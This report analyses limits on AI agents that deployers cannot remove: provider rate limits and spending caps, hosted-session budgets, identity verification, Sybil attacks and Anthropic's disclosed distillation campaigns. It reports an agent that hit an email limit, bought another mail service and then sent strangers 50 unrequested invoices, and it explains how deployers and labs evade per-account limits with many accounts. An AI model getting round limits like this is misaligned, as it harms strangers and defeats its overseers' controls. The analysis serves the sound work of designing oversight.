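# Limits on AI agents that a deployer's own code cannot remove: quotas, spending caps, agent identity and compute

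## Who runs an AI agent, and where a limit can be placed

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps. A language model works out each step, and ordinary software carries it out. Agents write code, answer customers, buy goods and send mail. The model provider is the company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work. The deployer also writes or configures the program around the model, known as the scaffold or orchestration code. This program calls the model repeatedly, stores the agent's memory, gives it tools such as a browser or a bank card, and can start more copies of the agent.

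This division of labour creates a safety problem. Developers train models to behave cautiously, but that caution applies to each call separately, and a deployer can run a cautious model in an endless loop or in hundreds of copies. This has led to interest in limits outside the deployer's program: quotas at the model provider, caps on payments, identity checks and registration, and limits on computing power.

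Sources use the key terms differently. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for Australia's industry department, separate the "harness", which runs the loop, from the "scaffold", which connects the model to tools and memory. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), the two overlap in practice because the running software keeps reassembling the scaffold's contents. The deployer usually controls both, so this report uses "scaffold" for both. The meaning of "deployer" also varies. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) uses it for whoever operates an AI system and serves it to users, which can include a company that only hosts the model.

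### From a single call to an agent with no end date

A language model takes in text and returns text. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the service for calling Claude models as stateless by default, meaning that nothing carries over from one request to the next. The deployer's program therefore sends the whole conversation each time, and it can write the model's earlier replies itself. An optional feature stores the conversation on the provider's side, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request.

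Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes how a scaffold turns these exchanges into an agent. The scaffold sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. If the model's reply requests a tool, such as a command to run, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. A reply with no tool request is the final answer and ends the loop. A large task can take dozens of rounds. The deployer can also set a maximum number of rounds or a maximum cost, but both settings default to "No limit".

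The end of a loop need not be the end of the work. Suppose a firm wants an agent to earn as much money as possible and sets no end date. Its scaffold could proceed like this:

1. It asks the model for ten business ideas and saves the list.
2. It asks for a web page for the first idea, and the loop runs until the page is finished.
3. It starts a new loop with a short note on progress and a request to find customers.
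4. It repeats the cycle day and night, moving on to another idea whenever one fails.
5. The firm starts the same program 200 times.

Any of these calls could be ordinary traffic from a small business. The process is open-ended because of steps 4 and 5, both of which the scaffold performs. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) formally defines a scaffold as a deterministic program that, between queries to a model, may update its stored text, halt with an output, issue another query or keep running. Nothing in the definition guarantees that it ever halts. Copies are also easy to add. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account of the company's hosted agent service, describes scaling to many agents as a matter of starting many stateless harnesses.

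Real experiments have run agents similar to a single copy of the firm's. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, a research group gave one agent a small phone app and told it to grow the business "as much as possible, now". In 24 hours it made 1,129 tool calls and took in 320.7 million tokens, the units of text (often parts of words) that providers use to measure and bill model use. Two hundred copies at that pace would take in about 64 billion tokens a day.

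### Why the model and its training cannot bound the total

What matters for the firm's effect on the world is its aggregate activity: everything its agents do together over a period, across all calls, copies, accounts and services. As a rough formula,

aggregate activity = number of copies × calls per copy × work per call.

Training affects how much work a model does per call. It also affects, to some extent, how many calls each copy makes, since the model's reply can end a loop. The deployer sets the number of copies and can restart any loop that has ended. If a more cautious model does half as much per call, the deployer can restore the total by running twice as many copies.

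No single call contains the total either. *Phronix* (2026) describes how the surrounding program, or scaffold, selects which memories, instructions and tools reach the model at each step. The model in copy 137 receives that copy's task and history, and gets information about the other 199 only if the scaffold includes it. How much a model can infer depends on the design. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, contrasts systems in which the model directs the work with systems in which the scaffold does. In Agentless, one of the latter, each call is made without conversation history. A scaffold can also route different subtasks to different models, so that no one model handles the whole job. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) lists such routing as a component, alongside starting subagents.

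Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature in which the provider's server inserts a running countdown of tokens into the conversation, and the model paces its work accordingly. Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap". The deployer picks the starting figure, and the budget covers one loop, with each new instruction from the user starting a new loop. If the deployer's program shortens or rewrites the history, the server has no record of earlier token use and relies on the program to report what remains. The budget helps a deployer who wants the agent to finish tidily, but it does not count the combined token use of 200 copies.

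Anthropic's project to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much depends on the scaffold. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Anthropic reports that the effort succeeded after a switch to a platform that kept a shared map of the theorems still to prove. Dozens of agents then finished the proof in under two weeks, using about six billion output tokens. The model had to be good enough at mathematics, but the agents also needed better coordination to turn that ability into sustained collective work.

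A model's own restraint can still limit what an agent does. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test in which AIs devise businesses and compete for real profit, three models each ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service and sold nothing. In a second Bottleneck Labs experiment, with seven models, almost every agent sat idle most of the time. But a deployer who wants a more active agent can wake the idle copies or buy a different model.

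### What the firm has to obtain from others

The firm controls its scaffold completely, but the scaffold can't earn money on its own. The firm would also need much the same things that the experimenters had to give their agents. Bottleneck Labs gave its first agent unlimited tokens, a computer, a bank account, a virtual payment card and an email address. According to Faisal, each business in the Andon Labs test got a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email.

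The first place to put a limit is on model calls. Unless the deployer runs the model itself, every step taken by every copy of an agent goes through a provider that meters tokens and bills for them.

The firm also needs money to pay that bill and to buy advertising, hosting and goods, and it needs somewhere to receive its earnings. Banks, card networks and payment companies provide these services and can limit them. Spending on models and spending on purchases can differ greatly in size. In the seven-model experiment, the agents ran up around $2,800 in model costs but spent only about $360 on real-world transactions, according to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). A tight cap on their payment cards would not have limited the model costs. Where agents must pay for their own computing, a limit on their money also limits their computing. On a platform called iLands, which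 had more than 89,000 agents in early October 2026, 173 had gone dormant by September because their money ran out, according to Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”*.

The firm's copies also need access to counterparties, meaning the websites, merchants, mail services, customers and other agents they deal with. Each of these can refuse an unknown agent, ask who is responsible for it, or limit how often it returns.

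The last item is hardware. Running a scaffold takes little of it. In the Bottleneck Labs tests, each agent had one Mac mini, and the model ran elsewhere. Running a capable model takes far more hardware, but the firm needs that much only if it stops using the providers and runs an open-weight model itself, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download.

Each of these suppliers can impose a limit, but each sees only part of the firm's activity. *Visibility into AI Agents* points out that tool and service providers know only what passes through their own service. A mail company can count the firm's messages but not the tokens used to write them. If the firm spreads its 200 copies over several providers and banks, no supplier has a record of all its activity.

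### External limits and their near relations

An external limit is one that a party other than the deployer enforces, at a point the scaffold must pass through. Several other safeguards resemble it, but the deployer can override them.

| Kind of limit | Who enforces it | Who can loosen it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | The model, one call at a time | The deployer, by switching models or changing what the call contains | The model declines to write a deceptive advertisement |
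| Check inside the scaffold | The deployer's own program | The deployer | A maximum number of rounds in the agent loop |
| Self-set limit | Another party | The deployer | A maximum reply length that the deployer picks and the provider enforces |
| External limit | Another party | That party | A rate limit (a maximum number of requests or tokens in, say, a minute) that the provider fixes for an account |

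Limits that a firm sets for itself are easy to mistake for external ones because another company's servers enforce them. A budget that the firm enters on its provider's website may stop all 200 copies of its agent, but the firm can raise that budget a minute later. Such a limit is still useful against accidents.

A system outside the agent can still be under the deployer's control. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes technical systems and shared protocols "external to agents" that would shape how agents interact with the world, partly because training a model well doesn't assure a counterparty that some human will answer for an illegal instruction. A deployer could run some of those systems itself, such as a log of its agents' actions, and then switch them off. The deployer controls less when the provider hosts the scaffold. In Anthropic's hosted service, the loop runs on the company's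 infrastructure and a log of every session is kept outside the loop. This gives Anthropic a place to count agents' activity, which it doesn't have when it only answers calls. The deployer still decides what the agents are for and can go back to running its own loop.

The strength of an external limit depends on what it counts, who sets it, who can raise it, and what deployers can use instead once they reach it.

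The seven-model experiment shows why the last question matters. An agent running the model Qwen 3.8 was promoting a software-checking service when it reached a sending limit on its email. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026), it then bought a subscription to a second mail service and sent another 113 messages. The second service temporarily suspended the account. The agent then used a payment company's invoicing tool to send strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work nobody had ordered. Bottleneck Labs ended the run and voided the invoices. The mail companies set the sending limits and could lift them, so the limits were external on the second and third questions. They failed on the fourth because each limit counted only the messages in one account at one company. The agent could buy the same service from another mail company or reach strangers' inboxes with invoices.

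### Three kinds of deployer

How well a limit works depends on who meets it. The firm with 200 copies could have arrived there in three ways.

A careless deployer runs more than they intended because they left the default settings in place or forgot that copies of the agent were still working. Reid and colleagues observe that the technical barrier to deploying an agent is low and that consumers can approve their own use without going through a risk department, so careless deployers are probably common. Almost any limit helps, including one the deployer sets, provided it is on from the start. Anthropic recommends a budget as a good default for agents in regular commercial use but leaves the deployer to set it.

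A competitive deployer would accept a norm of, say, 20 copies of an agent if its rivals kept to it, but it runs 200 because one of them does. Appeals to restraint and self-set limits work only until the first rival ignores them. This deployer needs a limit that binds everyone in the market at once. If only one provider imposes a strict quota, the deployer may switch to another.

An adversarial deployer knows the limits and will pay to avoid them by opening more accounts, using another provider or running its own hardware. Much guidance on agents does not cover this case. Reid and colleagues explicitly leave out failures in which a human principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts, breaks the agreed rules. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), writing after a workshop on infrastructure for agents, do consider it. They expect that malicious actors may instruct AIs to accumulate as much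 financial power as possible, perhaps too quickly for regulators to oversee, and they warn that very strict limits on payments could drive agents towards less regulated financial systems. Against such a deployer, the useful measure of a limit is the price of getting around it. If a firm can spend $100 to avoid a limit and bring in $1,000 by doing so, it will avoid the limit.

An agent can also behave worse than its deployer intended. Bottleneck Labs had no wish to defeat anyone's mail limits, but it gave an agent an open-ended instruction to make money, and the agent looked for substitutes by itself. A mail company has to deal with much the same behaviour whether the deployer is careless or hostile.

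## Quotas and spending caps set by model providers

The provider of a hosted model can check each call against the customer's account on its own servers before the model runs. Providers apply both rate limits and spending caps at that point, and a spending cap is usually a maximum cost per month. For the firm with 200 copies of its agent, a rate limit only slows the copies down, while a spending cap can stop them.

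### The token bucket

According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company enforces its rate limits with the token bucket algorithm, which network engineers were using decades ago to share out bandwidth. The "token" in the name is a permit to send something and has nothing to do with text, so "unit" is a clearer word here.

The internet standard *General Characterization Parameters for Integrated Service Network Elements* (Shenker and Wroclawski, 1997) specifies a token bucket by its refill rate *r* and depth *b*. The bucket fills at *r* units per second until it holds *b*. A request of size *S* can pass only if the bucket holds at least *S* units, which it then uses up. Otherwise, the operator can delay the request, drop it or let it through marked as over the limit, as the textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* explains. Anthropic and OpenAI reject the request with an error.

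The most that can pass in a given time follows from simple bookkeeping. Suppose the bucket starts with *B₀* units and holds *B₁* after time *t*. At most *rt* units have flowed in, and every unit used came out of the bucket, so

units used ≤ *B₀* + *rt* − *B₁* ≤ *b* + *rt*.

The last step holds because the bucket can't start with more than *b* or end with less than zero. In the textbook's example, the bucket has a depth of four packets and refills at one packet every three milliseconds. A sender who starts with a full bucket and sends one packet per millisecond gets five through. The sixth fails because after five milliseconds the bound is 4 + 5/3, or about 5.7 packets.

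Anthropic allows a customer on its lowest standard tier to generate 400,000 output tokens a minute with its model Claude Opus 5.5. If the customer can save up one minute's unused allowance, it can generate up to 800,000 tokens in the first minute of use but at most 24.4 million in the first hour, an average of barely more than 400,000 a minute. The customer may be able to save less than that, since Anthropic notes that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one request per second. The saved allowance hardly affects the maximum over long periods, which is about 17.3 billion tokens after 30 days and keeps growing for as long as the agents run.

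A bucket also allows more total use by agents that run continuously. Unused allowance does not build up beyond *b*, so an office that uses a model eight hours a day can't spend the night's allowance in the morning. The firm's agents can run for all 24 hours and use three times as much under the same limit.

### What the providers count

Anthropic counts requests, input tokens and output tokens separately for each model or group of models, and totals them across the whole organisation, meaning the company or person that holds the account. All 200 copies therefore share one allowance, and starting 200 more does not enlarge it. A provider's quota can add up the work of copies that have no information about one another, which a model's training can't do. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, OpenAI also sets limits for the organisation and for projects within it.

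Both companies sort customers into tiers. The standard limits in late 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5 at Anthropic, and for the Astra, Sol and Terra models at OpenAI, were as follows:

| Provider and tier | Monthly cap | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Start | $500 | 4,000 | 2 million input, 400,000 output |
| Anthropic, Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 5 million input, 1 million output |
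| Anthropic, Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 10 million input, 2 million output |
| OpenAI, Build | $500 | 5,000 | 1 million |
| OpenAI, Launch | $5,000 | 10,000 | 4 million |
| OpenAI, Grow | $200,000 | 15,000 | 40 million |

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a tier called Build, which is Anthropic's second standard tier and OpenAI's first paid tier. Anthropic may start new organisations on an Evaluation tier with lower limits. Its Custom tier, above Scale, has no monthly cap, and customers arrange their limits with Anthropic's staff. OpenAI also has a free tier limited to $100 a month.

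OpenAI's and Anthropic's token limits are not directly comparable because the companies count tokens differently. OpenAI counts each request as the larger of the maximum reply length the deployer has set and the estimated length of the request. Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them, so setting a high maximum reply length does not use up any of the limit.

Anthropic gives most models a separate rate limit, so an organisation can get more total output by using several at once. The Start tier's published limits add up to 3.4 million output tokens a minute across all listed models, more than eight times the limit for Opus 5.5 alone. A single monthly cap covers all the models.

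Companies differ in how they apply allowances to customers. According to Mistral's *Usage limits*, rate limits apply to each workspace, a subdivision of a customer's organisation, and include a maximum number of tokens per month. A monthly token limit caps total use regardless of price. But if an organisation can have several workspaces, a limit on each one caps the organisation's total use only if the number of workspaces is also limited. The textbook gives the general rule that *N* senders, each with its own bucket, can together send up to *N* times as much as one sender. The same would apply to a firm that opened more accounts.

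### Cached input, batch jobs and sudden growth

Anthropic's input limit is looser for agents than it looks, because for most purposes Anthropic counts only uncached input against it. An agent's scaffold resends the whole conversation at every step, so most of the input is text that the model has already processed and that the provider can cache and reuse. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute and a cache that supplies 80 per cent of the input can process 10 million tokens a minute in total. An agent with a long, repetitive history can process even more.

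Batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later, have their own limits. An organisation on Anthropic's Start tier may have 200,000 batch requests waiting at a time, and one on Scale may have 500,000. Anthropic charges half price for batch requests. OpenAI limits the total input tokens queued for each model. Batches suit a scaffold that needs thousands of independent answers, such as a sales letter for every name on a list, but not a single agent that needs each answer before it can take its next step.

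Both companies also limit how quickly use can grow, even when it stays under the per-minute maximum. Anthropic's *Rate limits* calls this a ramp limit and defines it as the organisation's highest recent use of a model in one minute, plus a fixed step that varies by model. The ramp limit rises with use, up to the ordinary rate limit, and falls after a quiet period. If the step were 50,000 output tokens, a firm already using 50,000 a minute would need five minutes to reach 300,000. Cached input and batch jobs are exempt.

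OpenAI's corresponding rule of thumb is that once traffic reaches 1 million input tokens a minute, customers should increase it by no more than 50 per cent every 15 minutes. At that rate, a firm can go from 1 million to 38 million tokens a minute in two and a quarter hours. Growth limits protect the provider's servers from sudden surges in traffic and might give staff time to notice something odd, but a two-hour delay matters little to a firm that plans to run its agents for months.

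When a rate limit blocks a request, the scaffold can usually wait and try again, so the limit only delays the agent. The error message often includes the wait time in seconds, and OpenAI's official libraries retry such requests automatically. Retrying without a pause is counterproductive because failed requests also count toward OpenAI's per-minute limit.

### How long 200 copies can run

If each of the firm's 200 copies writes 1,500 output tokens a minute with Claude Opus 5.5, together they write 300,000, which is under the 400,000 that Anthropic's Start tier allows. They would be even further below the limit of 4,000 requests a minute. At the pace of the agent in Bottleneck Labs' 24-hour test, 200 agents would make about 157 tool calls a minute.

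Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens. The 200 copies therefore cost 0.3 × $20 = $6 a minute for output alone, and $500 lasts 500 ÷ 6 ≈ 83 minutes. Then every copy stops until the start of the next month, unless Anthropic grants a higher limit sooner. For each tier, counting output only and taking a month of 30 days, the result is:

| Anthropic tier | Monthly cap | Time until 200 copies stop | Copies the cap could fund all month |
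|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 83 minutes | 0.4 |
| Build | $1,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 0.8 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 23 days | 154 |
| Custom | None | No stop | No maximum |

Neither of the two lower caps would cover the $1,296 it costs to run one such copy for a month. The Scale cap would stop work only for the last week of the month, and a firm that limited itself to 154 copies would never reach it.

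On every tier with a monthly spending cap, the rate limit allows far more usage than the cap does. At the Start tier's 400,000 output tokens a minute, a month of Opus 5.5 would cost about $346,000, nearly 700 times the tier's cap. On Scale, full use of the output allowance would reach the $200,000 cap in three and a half days. Customers can therefore spend no more than the cap each month, and the rate limit affects only how quickly they can reach it. The Custom tier has no spending cap, only a negotiable rate limit.

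The money runs out faster once input tokens are counted. Two hundred agents that read as much as the one in the Bottleneck Labs test would take in about 44.5 million tokens a minute. That fits under the Start tier's limit only if more than 95 per cent comes from the cache. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.20 per million cached ones. If 96 per cent is cached, the input costs about $16 a minute, which brings the total to about $22. The $500 would then last 23 minutes and the $200,000 a little over six days. This is a rough estimate, since that agent ran on an OpenAI model and other agents may read much less.

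A spending cap lasts longer with a cheaper model. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.50 per million output tokens when prompts are short enough. At that price, the same 300,000 tokens a minute cost 15 cents, so the $500 lasts more than two days. A full month costs $6,480, a small fraction of the Scale cap. A dollar cap also allows more tokens as models get cheaper. At Anthropic's listed prices, $500 buys 6.7 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, and 25 million from the more capable Opus 5.5.

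At the rate limit for Start, the lowest tier, Opus 5.5 could write the six billion output tokens of Anthropic's Fermat project in ten and a half days, for about $120,000. Start's spending cap is too low for such a project, but the Scale tier's cap would cover it with about $80,000 left over.

### Limits that customers set for themselves

The caps in the tables are external limits because the provider sets them and a customer can only ask for higher ones. Providers also let customers set their own limits. At Anthropic, for example, a customer can set any spending limit below its tier's cap. Requests fail once spending reaches that limit, but the customer can restore service before the month ends by raising or removing it.

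Customers can divide an Anthropic organisation into workspaces and give each a lower limit than the organisation's, which keeps one project from using up everyone's quota. But Anthropic provides an interface through which a program can change a workspace's rate limits. If the firm gives its scaffold the necessary permission, the scaffold can raise its own workspace's limit up to the organisation's maximum. The organisation's limits still apply even if the workspace limits add up to more.

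OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes an alert, which sends a notification and lets traffic continue, from a hard limit, which makes requests fail. Recorded spending can slightly exceed a hard limit because some extra use can go through while OpenAI's systems update. Anyone with the right permission can raise or remove a hard limit. OpenAI also assigns the organisation a separate usage limit, and the customer has to request an increase.

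Error codes identify which of these limits a scaffold has hit. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists one code for the assigned limit, others for limits that the customer set, and another for an empty prepaid balance. Buying $10 of prepaid credit limits spending to $10 only if automatic reloading is off. According to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, reloading is on by default during setup and refills the balance from the customer's payment method. A monthly limit on reloads is optional.

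Self-set limits can also protect a customer against theft. In July, the software developer Willison (2026) called for stricter spending caps on the keys that programs use to call a model. He wanted his applications to stop as soon as they reached a dollar limit he had set, because strangers could find an unprotected application and run up its bill. In that case the customer and the provider both want the cap to work, but a firm that intends its agents to run indefinitely has no reason to set a low one.

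### Whether quotas restrain agents

Providers give narrower reasons for these quotas than keeping people safe from agents that do too much. Anthropic says its limits are meant to prevent abuse, reduce unintentional overspending and share capacity fairly, with as little effect as possible on common patterns of use. OpenAI also cites abuse, fair access and the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is someone who floods the service with requests to overload it. The 200 copies don't do this. They pay for each call and stay below the limit, and any harm they do might fall on people who have never dealt with OpenAI.

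OpenAI's lower spending caps only briefly constrain a deployer who is ready to pay. OpenAI moves an organisation to a higher tier automatically according to the total credit it has bought: $5 for Build, $100 for Launch and $500 for Grow. By the time a prepaid customer reaches the $500 monthly limit, it has bought enough credit to qualify for Grow, whose cap of $200,000 a month is the first substantial limit it faces.

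Anthropic publishes no such price list for its tiers. It places organisations according to usage history and account standing, moves them up over time and accepts requests for an increase. It can use account standing to hold back a customer with a record of misuse. Usage history helps the deploying firm, because 200 busy agents build it up faster than a few cautious ones. Providers also have a reason to raise limits, since they earn more when customers use more.

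Providers count what burdens their own servers, which is sensible for running a service, but tokens are a poor measure of how agents affect other people. If each of the 50 false invoices in the Bottleneck Labs experiment had taken 1,000 output tokens to write, the whole set would have cost $1 at Opus 5.5's price. An agent that reads long documents all day and sends nothing would use far more of its quota.

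Quotas could still be useful as a restraint because they cover every copy in an organisation, the deployer can't edit them, and providers already enforce them at enormous scale. A provider could turn them into a safety limit by changing only the rule for increases, for instance by holding a customer at $1,000 a month until staff had learned what the customer's agents were for. Choosing a level is hard because the Fermat project and a swarm of money-making agents may use the same number of tokens, so a cap low enough to stop the swarm would also have stopped the proof. A review of each large customer could distinguish the two, but it would take time and depend partly on what the customer chose to reveal.

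Current quotas help most against careless deployers. If someone with a new Anthropic account forgets to stop a loop, it can spend at most $500. The same mistake could cost an established customer up to $200,000, so the limit customers set for themselves matters more as the provider's cap rises. Among competitive deployers, tiers restrain newcomers more than the big spenders they have to keep up with. A firm whose rival is on the Custom tier, with no cap, has a strong reason to apply for the same.

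### When the provider runs the agent loop

A provider that only answers individual calls has to infer from a stream of requests that an agent is making them. It can identify agents more easily when it runs the agent loop itself, as Anthropic does in its hosted service. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the deployer still chooses the model, instructions and tools. The service divides the work into sessions, each one a running instance of an agent working on a task.

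The stored record covers much of the aggregate activity. Anthropic's *Reference* lists the events the service logs, including each tool call, each new thread of work within a session, the tokens used by every model request, and the running total cost. Anthropic can therefore see, for example, that a session has been running for three days and has started 40 helpers.

A provider that runs an agent's loop can also stop it. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes an optional dollar cap on a session. Before each model request, the platform checks the session's cost so far, and once that reaches the cap, no thread can start another request. Requests already running still finish, so a session with a 50-cent cap might end at 53 cents. All threads share one budget, and each can overshoot by one request. With 200 threads and final requests of three cents each, the overshoot could reach $6.

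This limit is firmer than the token countdown that Anthropic can show a model, since the platform enforces it whatever the model does. Avilla (2026) explains the need for it in *Budgets*, a guide for developers at Anthropic: "An unattended agent has no natural stopping point on cost." For example, a coding agent may retry a failing test all night without its owner knowing until the bill arrives.

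The deployer, however, decides whether a session has a budget. It can raise or remove the budget at any time, and the session then resumes automatically. The budget also covers only one session. Anthropic lets customers schedule recurring runs, but a budget on a schedule applies to each run, not to their combined cost. A schedule that starts a session every hour with a $20 budget could spend $14,400 in a 30-day month.

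Anthropic's service also doesn't limit the number of copies enough to hinder the firm. An organisation may make 300 requests a minute to create agents, sessions and similar objects, so 200 sessions can start within a minute. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* also describes agents that, within a session, delegate tasks to other agents or write a program that runs many agents in the background. Stopping the main agent does not end such a program, although the session's budget can pause it. For 200 sessions that never paused, the running-time fee of $0.08 an hour per session would add about $11,500 a month to the roughly $259,000 charged for their output.

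OpenAI's multi-agent interface lets a deployer cap the number of subagents active at once. The cap includes subagents at every level, including those that other subagents start. But the deployer chooses the cap, and it applies to one tree of agents at a time, so a firm can run more subagents by starting another tree.

At Anthropic, an organisation's overall spending limit still applies to hosted sessions. A limit that the customer sets on its default workspace might not count or stop those sessions, so a deployer who relied on it could spend more than expected.

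A provider that hosts the agent loop could go further than Anthropic and OpenAI do now by setting a maximum running time that customers can't extend, limiting how many sessions an organisation can run at once, or requiring a person to approve each additional week of work. These rules would be external limits on how many copies of an agent run and for how long, which a limit on tokens per minute restricts only indirectly.

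These limits would work only if deployers stayed with the hosted service, and Anthropic offers direct access to the model as the normal choice for those who want to build their own agent loop. Many have ordinary reasons to do so. The hosted service stores conversations by design, so it does not qualify for Anthropic's zero-data-retention arrangement or for the agreement that American health organisations need for patient records. A hospital may have to run its own loop for that reason alone. As long as Anthropic sells direct access to the hospital, the firm with 200 copies can buy it too, and would then face only the account's rate limits and monthly cap.

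## Verifying account holders and detecting one deployer behind many accounts

A quota applies to one account, but a deployer can hold several, and *k* accounts with a limit of *L* each allow *kL* in total. The firm with 200 copies of its agent would need 519 accounts on Anthropic's Start tier, but only two on the Scale tier, to buy about $259,000 of Claude Opus 5.5 output a month.

Whether another account is worthwhile depends on its price. Let *c* be the cost of opening one, *p* the chance that the provider detects it, and *D* the loss that follows, which could include unspent credit, interrupted work and legal trouble. Each dollar of extra use then costs the deployer an additional

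(*c* + *pD*) / *L*.

If an extra Start account costs the firm $20 in total, avoiding the $500 cap adds only 4 cents to every dollar it spends on the model. The $5 of credit that OpenAI requires for its first paid tier hardly counts towards *c*, because the customer can spend it on tokens it wanted anyway. A provider can raise the surcharge by lowering the quota, making accounts harder to open, detecting more of the extra accounts, or making detection more expensive for the deployer.

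### The Sybil attack

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to escape a limit or rule that applies to each identity. Douceur analysed the problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) for peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store one another's files or share work. Such a network may keep copies of a file on several machines in case one is faulty or hostile, but this fails if they are really one machine using several names.

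Douceur's model helps the defender by assuming that every message arrives within a fixed time, nobody can jam the network, and cryptography works. But participants know one another only through messages. A participant can identify itself with a cryptographic key that nobody else can forge, but it can make as many keys as it likes. Other participants can therefore use a key to recognize a party that has come back, but they can't tell whether two keys belong to the same party.

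A participant can test newcomers without a trusted authority by setting a task that one machine could not do for two identities at once. One of Douceur's examples is a puzzle based on a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits. The tester picks a random number *y*, and the newcomer must quickly find text to put before and after it so that the hash of the whole ends in *n* zeros. The newcomer can only do this by trial and error. Each extra zero doubles the work, but the tester can still check an answer easily.

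Douceur proves two limits on such tests:

- An attacker with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present *ρ* identities. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest machine, so a machine 1,000 times as powerful can pass it 1,000 times.
- If the tests do not all happen at the same moment, one attacker can present any number of identities. It passes one test, frees its computer and takes the next.

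Recommendations do not solve the problem. If a participant accepts any newcomer that *q* accepted identities vouch for, attackers who hold *q* accepted identities can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of false ones. With *q* = 10, ten attackers can do this, and so can a single attacker with the resources of 11 minimal machines. Honest participants can also vouch for false identities by accident if they run their tests at different times. An attacker can use the same computer to present a different name to each group of ten, and each group will vouch for the name it saw. In a network of 1,000 honest participants, even the weakest attacker can obtain 100 identities this way.

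Douceur concludes that a network can keep out false identities only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone at the same time, and each identity needs more participants to vouch for it than there are bad participants in the whole system. He considers these conditions unrealistic at large scale.

All of this assumes that no trusted authority certifies that each identity belongs to a different party. If there is one, participants can check its certificates instead of using puzzles. Some systems depend on an authority implicitly. Douceur cites a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses and so relied on the organisation that allocates them. A proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would have weakened that protection, although it was unrelated to the storage network.

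A model provider starts from a better position than a peer-to-peer network because it creates every account. But it relies on email services, card issuers and governments to identify the people behind those accounts, so its limits weaken if theirs do. If a card issuer gives one customer many virtual card numbers, for example, two numbers no longer indicate two customers. Douceur's first limit also applies to any test based on money, because if a fee is low enough for a student to afford, a rich deployer can pay it a thousand times.

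### Who has to prove their identity

Account verification, which banks call "know your customer", means checking which real person or company holds an account. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes separate checks for businesses and individuals. A business gives its legal name and address. If asked, it also gives a tax or registration number and information about what it does or how it intends to use OpenAI. OpenAI may compare these details with official records and screen the applicant for risk. An individual shows a physical government-issued ID and may have to take a selfie.

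OpenAI lets each individual verify only one account or organisation, and may block access for anyone who attempts more. This check, which uses passports and driving licences as evidence, comes close to the one-to-one match between people and identities that Douceur wanted an authority to certify.

The rule still leaves a deployer considerable room to run several accounts. OpenAI may require verification before a customer can use certain products, features or models, but a customer who does not pass keeps its existing access. A deployer might therefore combine one verified account with several unverified ones if the models available to both are good enough for its agents. The limit of one organisation per person also does not restrict a deployer to one organisation. Each employee of a 519-person company could verify an account, and one owner can lawfully control several companies.

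Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks that the company is introducing for "a few use cases". A customer may face one when trying to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. Individuals need a physical photo ID and may need to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation needs the same, plus its legal name, address and registration number. The guide has no one-per-person rule.

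Both companies therefore know much more about some customers than others. Even complete verification would only tell each company who holds its own accounts, so a deployer who honestly passes both OpenAI's and Anthropic's checks still gets a quota from each.

### The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026

Large networks of false accounts already exist. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic, the laboratories were distilling Claude, which means training a weaker model on its outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic's terms prohibit competitors from distilling Claude.

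| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence behind the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and politically sensitive questions | Coordinated timing, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer use, and vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
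| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use and orchestration | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Anthropic attributed all three campaigns with "high confidence". It also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies confirmed seeing the same actors on their own platforms.

In the DeepSeek campaign, the accounts sent similar traffic in a synchronised pattern, which Anthropic interpreted as a way to spread the load, keep the service reliable and avoid detection. Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced training data for a reasoning model. Moonshot's campaign used hundreds of accounts, whose different types made them harder to recognise as a single operation. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected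 nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

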